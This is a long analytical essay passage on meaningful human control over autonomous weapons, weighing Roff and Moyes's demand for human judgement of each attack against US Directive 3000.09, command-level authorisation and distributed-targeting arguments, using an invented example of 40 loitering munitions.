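The process they have in mind could begin when an army acquires a weapon that can find and strike scattered objects of one type. The army launches the weapon with a single order, and its lawyers describe everything the weapon hits as one attack because it all followed from one decision. Other armies do the same until this becomes the normal meaning of "attack", without any state amending the treaty or openly breaking it. The law still requires a legal judgement for every attack, but one judgement now covers an area and a period that would once have needed dozens.

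Roff and Moyes call this a "progressive dilution of the law", in which the idea of an attack spreads from the tactical level to the operational and strategic levels. They want to counteract it by requiring meaningful human control. The commander would have to know enough to judge the attack, regardless of how the army's lawyers classified it.

A definition of "attack" with a single maximum size or duration would fit some places badly. Moyes points out that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area on land. A control rule can instead take account of such differences, and he expects it to encourage more specific legal assessments of smaller events.

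The same fear explains why Article 36 does not trust legal reviews of weapons to solve the problem. Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the organisation takes its name, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Moyes asks how such a review can remain meaningful if the weapon is undermining the tests that reviewers apply to it. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) repeats the warning about "expanding interpretations" of the word, but argues that reviews would be useful once states had adopted a new duty of human control. Reviewers would then check whether each weapon allowed that control.

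This is a prediction, and Roff and Moyes name no army that has already widened the term in this way. There is some evidence of pressure in that direction. In a *Foreign Policy* post that Conn quotes, Roff wrote that her survey of existing weapons showed a push for better target identification and for systems that can take on more tasks and "vaguer tasks". *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, defends the view that launching an autonomous weapon is still a human decision. But it accepts that operators might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions", which software would then apply to individual targets, and this is close to what Roff and Moyes fear.

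The ICRC's 2025 position defines "attack" narrowly, counting each engagement as a separate one. But it also holds that all these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon, so a commander could make 40 legal judgements at once about objects that nobody has yet seen. Roff and Moyes worry that a broad definition would let commanders know too little about what they are attacking, but this could happen under a strict definition too. Their requirement that the commander know enough about each attack might prevent it.

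### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes list four elements that strengthen human control over a technology. They offer these as working tools for negotiators and do not claim the list is complete. The table's right-hand column applies each element to the company commander's 40 munitions in the invented example.

| Element | What it involves | For the 40 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | The weapon behaves as expected within known limits, fails safely, and allows users to find out why it acted as it did | Testers know which other radars could trigger a strike, and a munition that loses its position stops searching |
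| Accurate information for the user | The user understands the intended outcome, the weapon and the context of use | The commander knows why the radars matter, how the munitions recognise them and what else is in the area |
| Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention | A person starts the weapon while the information is still relevant, and something can intervene later | The commander launches on that morning's reports and can recall the munitions |
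| Accountability to a certain standard | People expect consequences for what they do or fail to do, and others can identify who was responsible | An inquiry can trace a wrong strike to the launch decision, the intelligence or a faulty sensor |

Moyes treats the commander's judgement as central to this scheme. Information about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings may come from many people and machines, but at some point it has to come together so that somebody can make an informed decision. A reliable weapon does not help much if the person launching it does not know what is in the search area.

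Roff and Moyes call for timely intervention, but they say it may come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. No human can act in a picosecond, so an automatic cut-out could meet this part of the test in some cases, although a person must always start the weapon.

In its 2013 list, Article 36 asked for information on why any specific object was a proposed target, which an operator cannot have at launch if the weapon has not yet found the object. The 2016 list replaces this with information about the context of use. Moyes still wants the commander to be able to assess a specific military objective, but an objective can be a group of vehicles. The newer wording fits weapons like the sensor-fused shell more easily.

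Roff and Moyes say that control has to be "sufficient" in each of the four elements, but they set no threshold for any of them and say that governments must decide what is sufficient. The 2017 paper also sets no threshold, but it turns the elements into questions for weapon reviewers, such as whether a commander can change the weapon's parameters after activation and what the weapon can report back.

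### Control before, during and after hostilities

Roff and Moyes divide human control into three layers, which follow one another in time.

Before hostilities, control depends on how people design, buy and test a weapon and train others to use it. Designers can make a weapon predictable only in certain conditions, so they also need to give guidance on where soldiers may use it. Roff and Moyes argue that scientists can restrain a technology, citing the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared the results. But Roff and Moyes doubt that weapon designers will do something similar by themselves, because there is no agreement yet on what form of human control to build in.

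During hostilities, a commander applies the weapon and the guidance to a particular place and time, weighing the expected result against the risk of unwanted ones. Roff and Moyes derive the whole requirement from this layer because this is where a weapon selects targets and applies force to them.

After hostilities or a particular attack, systems of accountability establish who was responsible. People who expect this are also likely to behave more carefully beforehand.

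These three layers are separate from the three levels of war. A general at the operational level and a captain at the tactical level may both be acting during hostilities. Article 36's summary of the paper says that people must control attacks at the tactical level "as well at other levels". Engineers, generals and political leaders therefore all have a role, but their work does not remove the need for a judgement about each attack. The paper states that orders from a human at the operational or strategic level are not enough to meet the standard.

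Roff and Moyes's position therefore differs from the view that control spread over a weapon's whole life cycle can replace a commander's decision. If testers have found that a munition identifies radars correctly 99 times in 100, the company commander can use that figure, but still cannot tell from it whether there is a clinic beside the next radar.

### Whether the law requires judgement attack by attack

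Few people in this debate deny that the law addresses human beings. Wood relies on the same idea when he argues that only people can carry out attacks, and Sari agrees that legal obligations stay with humans, but they draw different conclusions from it. A person can owe a duty and still use a machine to perform part of it, like a gunner who uses radar to find the range.

The best reply is that a range-finding radar helps someone make a judgement, whereas a weapon that finds its own objective may leave nobody to make one. This reply is persuasive if the law requires someone to make a judgement about that objective, but much less so if it requires only that a commander do everything feasible beforehand.

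To support their reading, Roff and Moyes "infer" that the drafters of Article 57 meant humans to use their judgement in each attack, because the article places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. They cite no record of the negotiations. In the parts of the record that Sari examined, states argued about which ranks should bear the duties and how much certainty attackers could achieve. The drafters may have written about people only because they expected people to make these decisions.

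Roff and Moyes's argument does not need the inference. Lawyers interpret a treaty mainly from its wording, context and purpose, and normally use the drafting record to confirm a reading or clear up an ambiguity. The wording supports Roff and Moyes because it requires attackers to weigh the harm and advantage of "an attack" and to cancel "an attack" in certain circumstances. A person who has only approved a month of operations in general terms has not made these judgements about an attack.

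But the wording is less helpful on timing. A duty to judge every attack does not obviously require a pause between attacks. The company commander might consider each possible strike before launch, as the ICRC recommends, and then order all 40 together. If the commander could foresee the relevant facts, it is hard to see what their judgement would lack. The objection to a weapon moving from attack to attack therefore depends heavily on the claim that commanders will know too little in advance.

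### Whether attacks belong to the tactical level

Roff and Moyes say that control must exist at the lowest level at which the law requires human judgement, which they take to be the tactical level. But Article 57 covers people who plan an attack, and many of them work above that level. The staff of an air headquarters might choose a particular bridge as a target, as well as the bomb, the hour and the direction of approach. They would then have planned an attack within the meaning of Article 57, even if their headquarters directs a whole campaign.

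A commander's rank is a poor guide to how much they know about an attack. Suppose a president watches live pictures of one house and orders a strike on it. The president acts at the strategic level, and Roff and Moyes write that meaningful human control "precludes" a commander at that level from meeting the preconditions for control over attacks. American doctrine puts a corps commander at the tactical level, yet the president may know far more about this strike than the corps commander knows about most of the corps's attacks.

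Roff and Moyes have a good answer if they treat "tactical" as a description of the decision. A president who judges one strike is then making a tactical decision. So are the staff who plan the attack on the bridge, although the crew may have to check that nothing has changed. On this reading, the argument opposes only general orders that cover attacks nobody has examined. The reading also fits the summary's statement that control is necessary at other levels too.

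Under this reading, however, the word "tactical" adds little, because anyone from a captain to a president can meet the requirement by making an informed judgement about the particular attack. Roff and Moyes's case would be stronger without the claim that certain levels of command can never exercise control over an attack.

### Whether knowledge thins as an attack widens

Moyes argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer duration "necessarily mean reduced control". People and vehicles enter the area in ways the commander could not anticipate. The commander's aims may also change after launch.

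The risk can grow quickly with the area and duration of a search. Suppose, using an invented rate, that in any square kilometre, in any hour, there is a one in 1,000 chance that a civilian vehicle matching the target profile will arrive without the commander's knowledge. If arrivals are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for a one-hour search of one square kilometre and about 45% for a six-hour search of 100 square kilometres. Over a province of 10,000 square kilometres for 30 days, the commander should expect about 7,200 of them. A level of ignorance that seems acceptable for a shell may therefore not be acceptable for a long search.

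Better surveillance could weaken the link between the size of an area and how little a commander knows about it. A commander with drones over the whole 100 square kilometres might know more about that area than an artillery officer with an old map knows about a single field. So "necessarily" is too strong, unless we assume that the commander's sources of information don't change.

Roff and Moyes could answer that this counterexample supports their argument. A commander who receives live information can use it to judge a new attack or stop the weapon, which is what they want. The information adds no human control if nobody looks at it. Information gathered after a general signs an order cannot improve that order, so someone has to be able to act on news that arrives on the twenty-fifth day.

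This premise is the strongest part of the argument. It explains why a 30-day order covering a province is worse than a six-hour launch, but because the difference is one of degree, it does not establish that six hours is short enough.

### A rule about a unit with no agreed limits

Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined the limits of an individual attack in practical terms. They say it is at least partly an open question how close together the targets should be and how long the attack may last. Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles, which it might be reasonable to attack individually with an autonomous weapon if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less of the area. Moyes asks when a legal assessment becomes unreasonable, and admits that neither the law alone nor his four elements immediately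 provide the answer.

The concession is serious because nobody can enforce a ban on moving from one attack to the next without knowing where an attack ends. An army could claim to comply by treating a whole month of fighting as one attack. Article 36's own wording has not always been clear. One of its statements asks for meaningful control over "every individual use of weapons", and explains this as a process of human decision-making for "each individual attack". But launching 40 munitions might be one use of weapons and 40 attacks. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* reasonably asked the British government to set out what autonomous weapons imply for the concept of an individual attack, although Article 36 had no complete answer either.

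The argument also appears circular, because people must control each attack and must also use the idea of control to decide how large an attack may be.

We can avoid this circularity by defining an attack in terms of what a commander can know. An attack would then be no larger than the set of strikes about which a commander can make one informed legal judgement. If new facts call for another judgement, another attack has begun. Roff and Moyes do not give this definition, but it is close to Article 36's test from 2013, and one can apply it without first knowing what an "attack" is.

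The rule would not produce a clear line, because two careful officers might disagree about whether they know enough to treat a launch as one attack. But the law already tolerates similar uncertainty about proportionality. Article 36 noted in 2013 that nobody can say exactly where the balance lies, and that people have to make a moral judgement. The rule would still have substance, though its vagueness makes it harder to enforce and gives states a reason to add firmer limits on area and time.

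In the invented example, the company commander could treat the launch as one attack if the radars belong to one air-defence network, the reports on the area are recent, and the commander can recall the munitions. If a different enemy unit then moved its radars into a village that the reports had described as empty, that would call for a new judgement, and the munitions should not strike there under the original order.

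The headquarters that authorises searches across the province for 30 days has not judged the attacks that will follow. Roff and Moyes would let its order set the outer limits, provided that an officer with current information made a fresh judgement before each launch. They would object if subordinate officers only reloaded the launchers, or if the munitions launched themselves whenever the previous batch ran out.

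### Positive and negative control

In December 2016 Roff published another paper for the CCW, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, with support from Canada's defence department. She asked whether the campaigners' phrase and the American one could be reconciled. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's 2024 essay *Magnifying human confusion*, she described her answer, writing that the two phrases are "essentially saying the same thing" once one looks at what the law requires.

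Roff gave two reasons. First, the US Defense Department's law of war manual states that the duties of distinction and proportionality apply to persons, not to the weapons themselves, which matches the first premise of her paper with Moyes. Second, she argued that these duties require commanders to make some things happen and prevent others. American doctrine makes a similar distinction between positive control, the assurance that forces will carry out authoritative instructions, and negative control, the prevention of any unauthorised use.

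For the 40 munitions, positive control would mean that they search the assigned area and strike the assigned type of radar when the commander orders it. Negative control would mean that they do not launch without an order, leave the area or carry on after a recall. A commander's judgement can have no effect without both kinds of control. The 2017 Article 36 paper similarly describes control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the functioning of a technology.

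But a weapon could be under complete positive and negative control without anyone judging individual attacks. If the headquarters orders a 30-day search and the munitions do exactly what it authorised and nothing else, both kinds of control are complete, because they ensure only that the order is obeyed, however broad it is. Roff's comparison therefore shows that the two sides agree about who bears the legal duties, but not that they agree about how often a person has to exercise judgement. Article 36's phrase specifies individual attacks, while the American standard refers only to "the use of force".

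According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), Roff argued that commanders could keep making the judgements behind distinction, proportionality and precaution only if states accepted serious limits on deploying autonomous weapons. She also considered learning systems unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. If the two phrases meant the same thing, the American one was also demanding on her account.

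### Control as processes and rules

Roff's 2024 essay appeared a week after people from more than 140 countries met at a conference in Vienna to discuss regulating autonomous weapons. She complained that campaigners, academics and politicians had misunderstood human control for a decade. She described it as a set of processes and rules that people create and govern. It had never meant direct physical control over a weapon, she wrote, and it did not require a person to pull a trigger for each shot or press a button for each engagement.

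She pointed out that no one has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether from a sling or a longbow. She also thought it wrong to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a human fires the mortar. But she rejected the common argument that autonomous weapons will be as precise as guided munitions, because autonomy and precision are different properties and a bomb can be both autonomous and unguided.

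The essay fairly describes what the earlier work said about physical control. Article 36 accepted in 2013 that an attack could have several targets, and used a shell that finds its own target as an example of existing practice. The 2016 paper also allowed multiple applications of force within an attack. Roff and Moyes did not demand human approval of every strike, so criticism of them on that ground is mistaken.

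The essay represents the 2016 paper less faithfully on higher command. To show that control was always a broad idea, Roff quotes the paper's line about viewing it "beyond limited engagements". That line introduces the three layers, and the same paper says that control elsewhere cannot replace judgement about each attack. The essay omits this and the rule that a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order. Someone who read only the essay might therefore think that a general's 30-day authorisation was enough, because it is a process with rules.

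She also sounds less committed to the attack as the unit. She credits Moyes with choosing it and agrees that it makes sense conceptually, because the law regulates attacks, but she finds it less useful for the legal review of weapons. If a weapon can be used lawfully, she writes, the level of analysis "does not necessarily matter" for that purpose. She is right about legal review, because reviewers assess a weapon before anyone has planned a particular attack. She adds that meaningful human control covers more considerations than a legal review does, so she is not withdrawing the requirement to judge each attack, though she gives it less prominence than it had in 2016.

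Roff's essay leaves much undecided. In one of her examples, an aircraft flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, selects a munition, attacks and returns home. Roff says this could be "completely permissible" under either meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment, or it might not be. The essay does not address whether a commander has judged the attack or whether the aircraft could begin a second one by itself, which she and Moyes would have asked in 2016.

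The essay focuses instead on authority. People in a chain of command hold different degrees of authority and can delegate tasks, though not always permissibly. Roff calls delegation "the rub" with autonomous weapons, and thinks arguments about technical limits or human dignity often disguise it. She says the rules for permissible delegation are beyond the essay's scope.

This framing separates two things that an army might call delegation. When a general delegates the decision to launch to a captain, the captain gains both discretion and the legal duties that come with it, and can refuse if the village is no longer empty. When the captain leaves that decision to a munition, the munition takes on no duties, and no one has judged that attack unless the captain already has. The 2016 paper allows the first kind of delegation but not the second. Roff's later essay neither repeats this position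 nor gives a reason to abandon it.

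## The case for judgement exercised at command level

Roff and Moyes require a human judgement about each attack and do not accept an order from headquarters as a substitute. Many military writers reply that commanders can exercise the necessary judgement when they give the order, if they understand the weapon and restrict what it may do. On this view, people do most of the judging before the weapon is launched. The main American policy on autonomous weapons allows for this view but does not state it explicitly.

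### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2023, called the update "not a major policy change". He also told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

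The central rule in the U.S. Department of Defense's directive is that weapon designs must allow "commanders and operators", of whatever rank, to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Before development begins, reviewers check that the design makes this possible in the "envisioned planning and employment processes", so some of that judgement can take place during planning. The directive also requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who each command all American forces in a region or for a worldwide function, to use the weapons as approved and include them in mission planning where appropriate. It neither makes their plans a substitute for judgement at lower levels nor rules that out.

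A separate rule on use requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive therefore requires a fresh judgement for each attack only if that law does.

The Pentagon has not fixed how much judgement is "appropriate". In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government called the word flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the type of fighting. It explained in the same paper that judgement meant human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

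The directive also does not require a person to approve each engagement. It permits weapons that select and engage targets unaided, and sets conditions for building and using them. One condition is that the weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. This should prevent a munition from straying or searching after its time is up. But the limit depends on what the commander intended, so a 30-day search of a province could meet the condition as easily as a six-hour search of a valley.

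Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on its intended use:

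| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a tank formation that the operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles | No | It defends the ship locally, against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects a base by firing at people | Yes | The exemption for local defence covers only objects |
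| Autonomous jammer that disables drones electronically | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Loitering munition that searches for any radar of one type | Yes | A type of radar is a class of target, not a group that an operator has selected |

The 40 munitions in the invented example belong in the last row. The officials would review the munition and how the armed forces meant to use it, but would not see each launch. A modified version needs a new review if its mission, environment or targets differ substantially from those already approved. A munition cleared for short searches of open country might therefore need another review before the army adapted it to search a populated province for a month.

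The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, requires the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

### The update ordered in 2026

According to CSIS, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive and requires a review every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and there have been no reports of a new text since, so the 2023 version apparently remains in force.

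A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the phrase into law if enacted. Arms Control Today reported that the draft would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, monitoring data for the people in control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. A munition that nobody could contact after launch would have trouble meeting these conditions. The draft would therefore restrict command-level control more than the directive does, although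 none of these conditions requires a person to judge each attack.

In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". That statement leaves open whether a commander's decision covers one attack or a month of attacks.

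### Weapons that already act after the human decision

Armed forces have long used weapons that keep operating after the last human decision. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argued that any usable idea of human control must account for such weapons. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz later presented its revision as a Pentagon official.

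Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, and leaves computers to guide the missile. They hold that this pilot nevertheless has meaningful human control.

Horowitz and Scharre propose three conditions for meaningful human control. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon must be designed and tested so that it can be controlled, and its operators must be properly trained. Roff and Moyes's four elements, published a year later, largely overlap with these conditions, but Horowitz and Scharre's apply to "the use of weapons" and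 do not mention individual attacks.

In missile defence, unlike with the pilot's missile, one decision can lead to many engagements. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to its missiles. The crew can set it so that a person must approve each launch. If incoming missiles might arrive too fast for that, the captain can choose an automatic mode in which the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria, such as speed, height and heading. That one choice might lead to a dozen interceptions, although the crew can still stop the system.

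The US Army's C-RAM guns protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, explains that the system automatically detects and tracks an incoming round, then fires hundreds of shells at it. An operator certifies the target but typically has very little time to do so, and DiNapoli doubts that the operator is really in the loop. If anyone exercises judgement about these engagements, it is mainly the commander who decided where to put the gun and when to switch it on.

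Some homing munitions find their target only after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. For instance, a crew may select a particular group of tanks, which the missile then finds by itself.

A mine may explode years after the human decision to use it. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux (2026) discusses mines and missile defence as historical precedents. Deveraux argues that the American military has repeatedly let machines do part of the lethal work without direct human supervision, and that the preparation beforehand is what matters.

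These precedents are a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every engagement. If the law had always required such approval, the automatic mode of Aegis would have been unlawful from the start, and few governments would accept that. But Roff and Moyes do not require it either, so an opponent would have to show that states also accept weapons that move from one attack to the next under an old order.

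Most of the precedents operate within narrow limits, so they do not show this. Aegis protects a ship from objects flying towards it at great speed, and few civilian objects behave like that. A homing missile usually flies for seconds or minutes towards something its crew has chosen. The directive exempts supervised local defence and semi-autonomous munitions from senior review, but not munitions that search for targets, so American policy does not treat permission for the first two kinds of weapon as permission for the third.

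Mines lack a narrow time limit, but they are an awkward precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons. Under the 1996 protocol, armies may scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days and a back-up ensures that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. In 1997 states adopted a convention that bans anti-personnel mines altogether, largely because they go on killing civilians long after the soldiers who laid them have left. Most governments have joined the convention, though the United States has not.

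A defender of command-level control can answer with a closer precedent, the Harpy, which has been in service since the 1990s and searches for radars well away from the crew that launched it. Its use shows that at least some armed forces consider it acceptable to choose a class of target and a search area in advance. It does not show how large the area may be, or that other governments would approve of every use.

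Horowitz and Scharre also recognise that autonomy may add a new danger, because a weapon that fails could engage many targets inappropriately. The earlier estimate of 0.8 wrong strikes from 40 munitions assumed independent errors, which leave practically no chance that all 40 will be wrong. If the munitions instead share one flaw, such as a signal library that confuses the enemy's radar with a civilian one, there might be a 2% chance of 40 wrong strikes and a 98% chance of none. The average is still 0.8, but the result could be a catastrophe, a risk that a pilot who fires one missile does not run.

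### Decisions spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who has studied military targeting, bases her argument on how air forces work. Her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* criticises the idea that human control consists of one person's final decision. A pilot may drop a guided bomb on coordinates that a staff has chosen, without seeing the target. Other people have already assessed the intelligence, estimated the civilian harm and selected the bomb. The pilot still has a role, but others exercised most of the judgement earlier.

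If this is right, a rule that puts a human at the final step may protect very little, and might even draw attention away from the people whose choices matter more. DiNapoli, citing Ekelhof, says that national security decisions are widely dispersed, and adds that the phrase "human in the loop" is unhelpful because anyone can redraw the loop.

He compares this with a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed by itself. The driver is in the loop if the process is defined to include steering and switching the system on, but only supervises it if the process is defined as keeping a distance from the car in front. The human role is similarly hard to classify in the US Air Force's plan for drones to escort fighter aircraft. An official described the human pilot as "calling plays" for the drones. This might count as being in the loop, although former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh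 Rasmussen regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

DiNapoli's most telling case is a naval accident. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The navy blamed the crew, but civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. The designers had affected what happened on the bridge through choices they made long before the collision.

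The case also exposes a weakness in the argument from process, because influencing an event is different from making a judgement about it. The designers influenced every turn the ship would make, but they did not consider whether it should make any particular turn, such as the one to port in front of that tanker.

The same thing could happen in targeting. An analyst might confirm on Monday that a house is a headquarters, and a lawyer might approve the strike on Tuesday, believing that the family next door has left. A planner then chooses the bomb on Wednesday, and a pilot drops it on Friday. All four have done their jobs, but nobody has checked whether the family came back. When everyone has some control, it is possible that no one judges the attack that actually takes place.

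Ekelhof's defenders can reply that work spread across many people can still be supervised. In a well-run headquarters, one officer has the authority to approve the strike and must bring together what the others have found. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which describes control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, similarly calls on governments to specify "where, when, and by whom" human judgement is exercised. This would help in the case of the house, because someone would have been responsible for asking about the family on Friday.

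The reply works well for an ordinary air strike, because every stage concerns the same target. It works less well for a weapon that searches for its own target. The analyst, lawyer and planner can study a type of radar, but not the particular vehicle that the munition will find hours into its search. Ekelhof's pilot may know little about the target, but other people have examined it, whereas possibly nobody has examined the vehicle that the munition finds.

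The argument from process therefore shows that the person who presses the button need not be the one who makes the judgement. This counts against judging a weapon solely by whether someone approves its final step, but it doesn't show that an army can do without a judgement about the particular attack. Moyes, who also expects a commander's information to come from many people, could accept nearly all of the argument.

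### Authorisation as an exercise of judgement

The most direct defence of command-level control is that authorising a weapon is itself a judgement about the use of force. According to an account in Just Security, a commander decides whether to deploy the weapon, and can then restrict it to a defined area, certain categories of military objective and a limited period. These choices can have more effect than a last-minute intervention, especially if the operator is tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine.

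Commanders do not need to be programmers, just as, the essay points out, nobody expects them to have a deep understanding of the physics of bullets and bombs. They need to know how a weapon might fail in the conditions where they plan to use it, and specialists can tell them. For example, an officer who knows that a munition confuses two types of radar, one of them civilian, can exclude the district where the civilian type is common. This prevents mistakes that an operator with ten seconds to decide might not notice.

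Deveraux develops this into a proposal for American policy. He thinks the directive gives detailed rules on developing autonomous weapons but too little guidance on using them. His framework has four parts:

- **Certification:** the people who plan with or employ these weapons need special training.
- **Authority:** a trained and certified staff plans a lawful engagement before the commander may launch.
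- **Restrictions:** the staff works through a checklist and sets limits that suit the mission.
- **Accountability:** units report and investigate mistakes, and others learn from them.

Under the second part, the planning process provides the "appropriate judgment" that a launch requires. Deveraux compares this to the authority to release other destructive munitions, where nobody expects another decision after firing.

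Deveraux also claims that humans are always in control of autonomous weapons, because humans design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. By that reasoning, whoever designed and launched a weapon that roamed a continent for a year would control its attacks, and hardly anyone would accept that. His case is better without the claim, since his checklist and restrictions would be pointless if launching a weapon guaranteed control.

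His framework is also less favourable to a general's standing order than it may seem. He says that planning a military engagement can satisfy the need for judgement, and warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels. A company commander who plans and launches one search fits this description, but a headquarters that approves a month of searches that nobody has planned fits it much less well.

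In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI*, Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues that people want human control for several purposes, including safety, responsibility and dignity, and that each may call for different arrangements. Good testing and a well-chosen search area may spare more civilians than a hurried approval of each strike. Holding a commander responsible for an attack requires that they knew enough when they authorised it. Her argument makes it harder to insist on one point of control for every purpose, but it doesn't show that early authorisation serves all of them.

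The Dutch government has held a similar view for a decade. In 2015 two of its advisory bodies, on international affairs and on international law, distinguished between the narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and strikes its target, and a "wider loop", in which people set the target criteria, choose the weapon, weigh the expected civilian harm and decide to deploy. The advisers thought the wider loop could provide meaningful human control, and the government largely agreed. Their definition of autonomous weapons covered those whose attacks no human can stop after launch, so people had to exercise all the necessary judgement before launch.

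### When circumstances change after launch

A commander can judge only the facts that exist, or seem likely, at the time of authorisation, and this is a difficulty for all these writers. Just Security concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change. For example, refugees may fill a road that was empty when the commander authorised the attack. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack when such facts become apparent, which a commander cannot do if their judgement ended at authorisation.

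Supporters of prior authorisation can answer that every weapon leaves some interval between the decision and the strike. A shell may take half a minute to land and a cruise missile more than an hour, and a child can walk into the target area during either interval. The law does not require commanders to foresee everything. They can choose areas with few civilians, keep the search short, recall the weapon when new information arrives, and program it to break off the attack if it detects something unexpected.

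This answer is convincing only while the commander's information remains reliable, and how long that lasts depends on the place. Suppose a farming district has a 1% chance each hour of a change that would call for a new judgement. If the commander accepts a 5% risk of relying on outdated facts, the authorisation can last about five hours. In empty desert, where the chance might be 0.1% an hour, it could last about 51 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why an authorisation needs an expiry time that suits the place, whatever the rank of the officer who signs it.

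A recall order could extend that time if someone is watching and the message gets through. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because the enemy may jam their radio links. If a commander expects to lose contact, the ability to recall the munitions is of little use, and the authorisation has to be sound for the whole flight. The Dutch definition at least allows for this, because it is based on the premise that nobody can intervene.

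### DiNapoli's case for the campaigners' phrase

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets, although someone who thinks control belongs mainly to planners and commanders might be expected to prefer the American standard. He thinks people should establish that control in various ways and at different stages, from development to use.

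DiNapoli argues that being "in the loop" describes where a person is but sets no minimum for what the person does. The term covers both someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on and someone who understands the target and could refuse to fire. He cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who requires a trained and well-informed human with enough time to deliberate. By that standard, the C-RAM operator's approval may contribute almost nothing.

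DiNapoli believes that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, but disjointedly. This makes his proposal easier for the Pentagon to accept. However, if existing practice already meets the standard, adopting the new phrase might not rule out any current use of autonomous weapons.

A requirement of meaningful control over targeting could apply to software that only proposes targets. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap in the use of AI to develop targets. CSIS likewise argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon. If a program lists 300 buildings and a commander quickly signs the list, the missiles that follow might not be autonomous, since a person has approved every target, but the commander may not have exercised judgement about any of them.

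People who use the same phrase can put the threshold in different places. DiNapoli and Article 36 both want meaningful human control, but he emphasises control at many stages, while Article 36 applies the phrase to individual attacks. A government could adopt his wording and still leave open whether anyone has to judge each attack.

### The company commander and the headquarters

In the first version of the invented example, a company commander launches 40 munitions for six hours over 100 square kilometres. Precedent gives this launch limited support, and the commander cannot rely on it alone. The Harpy searches for similar targets in a similar way, and long experience with missile defence systems such as Aegis shows that a commander need not approve each strike. But Aegis is a poor comparison for munitions that search such a large area of someone else's territory.

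The argument from process holds if the staff's work reaches the company commander. Intelligence officers may have established that the radars belong to one air-defence network, and technical staff may know which civilian radars could confuse the munitions. The commander can use their findings without repeating the work. If headquarters sends only a launch time and coordinates, the argument fails, because the commander lacks the information to judge the attack and the staff may not know what has happened in the area since morning.

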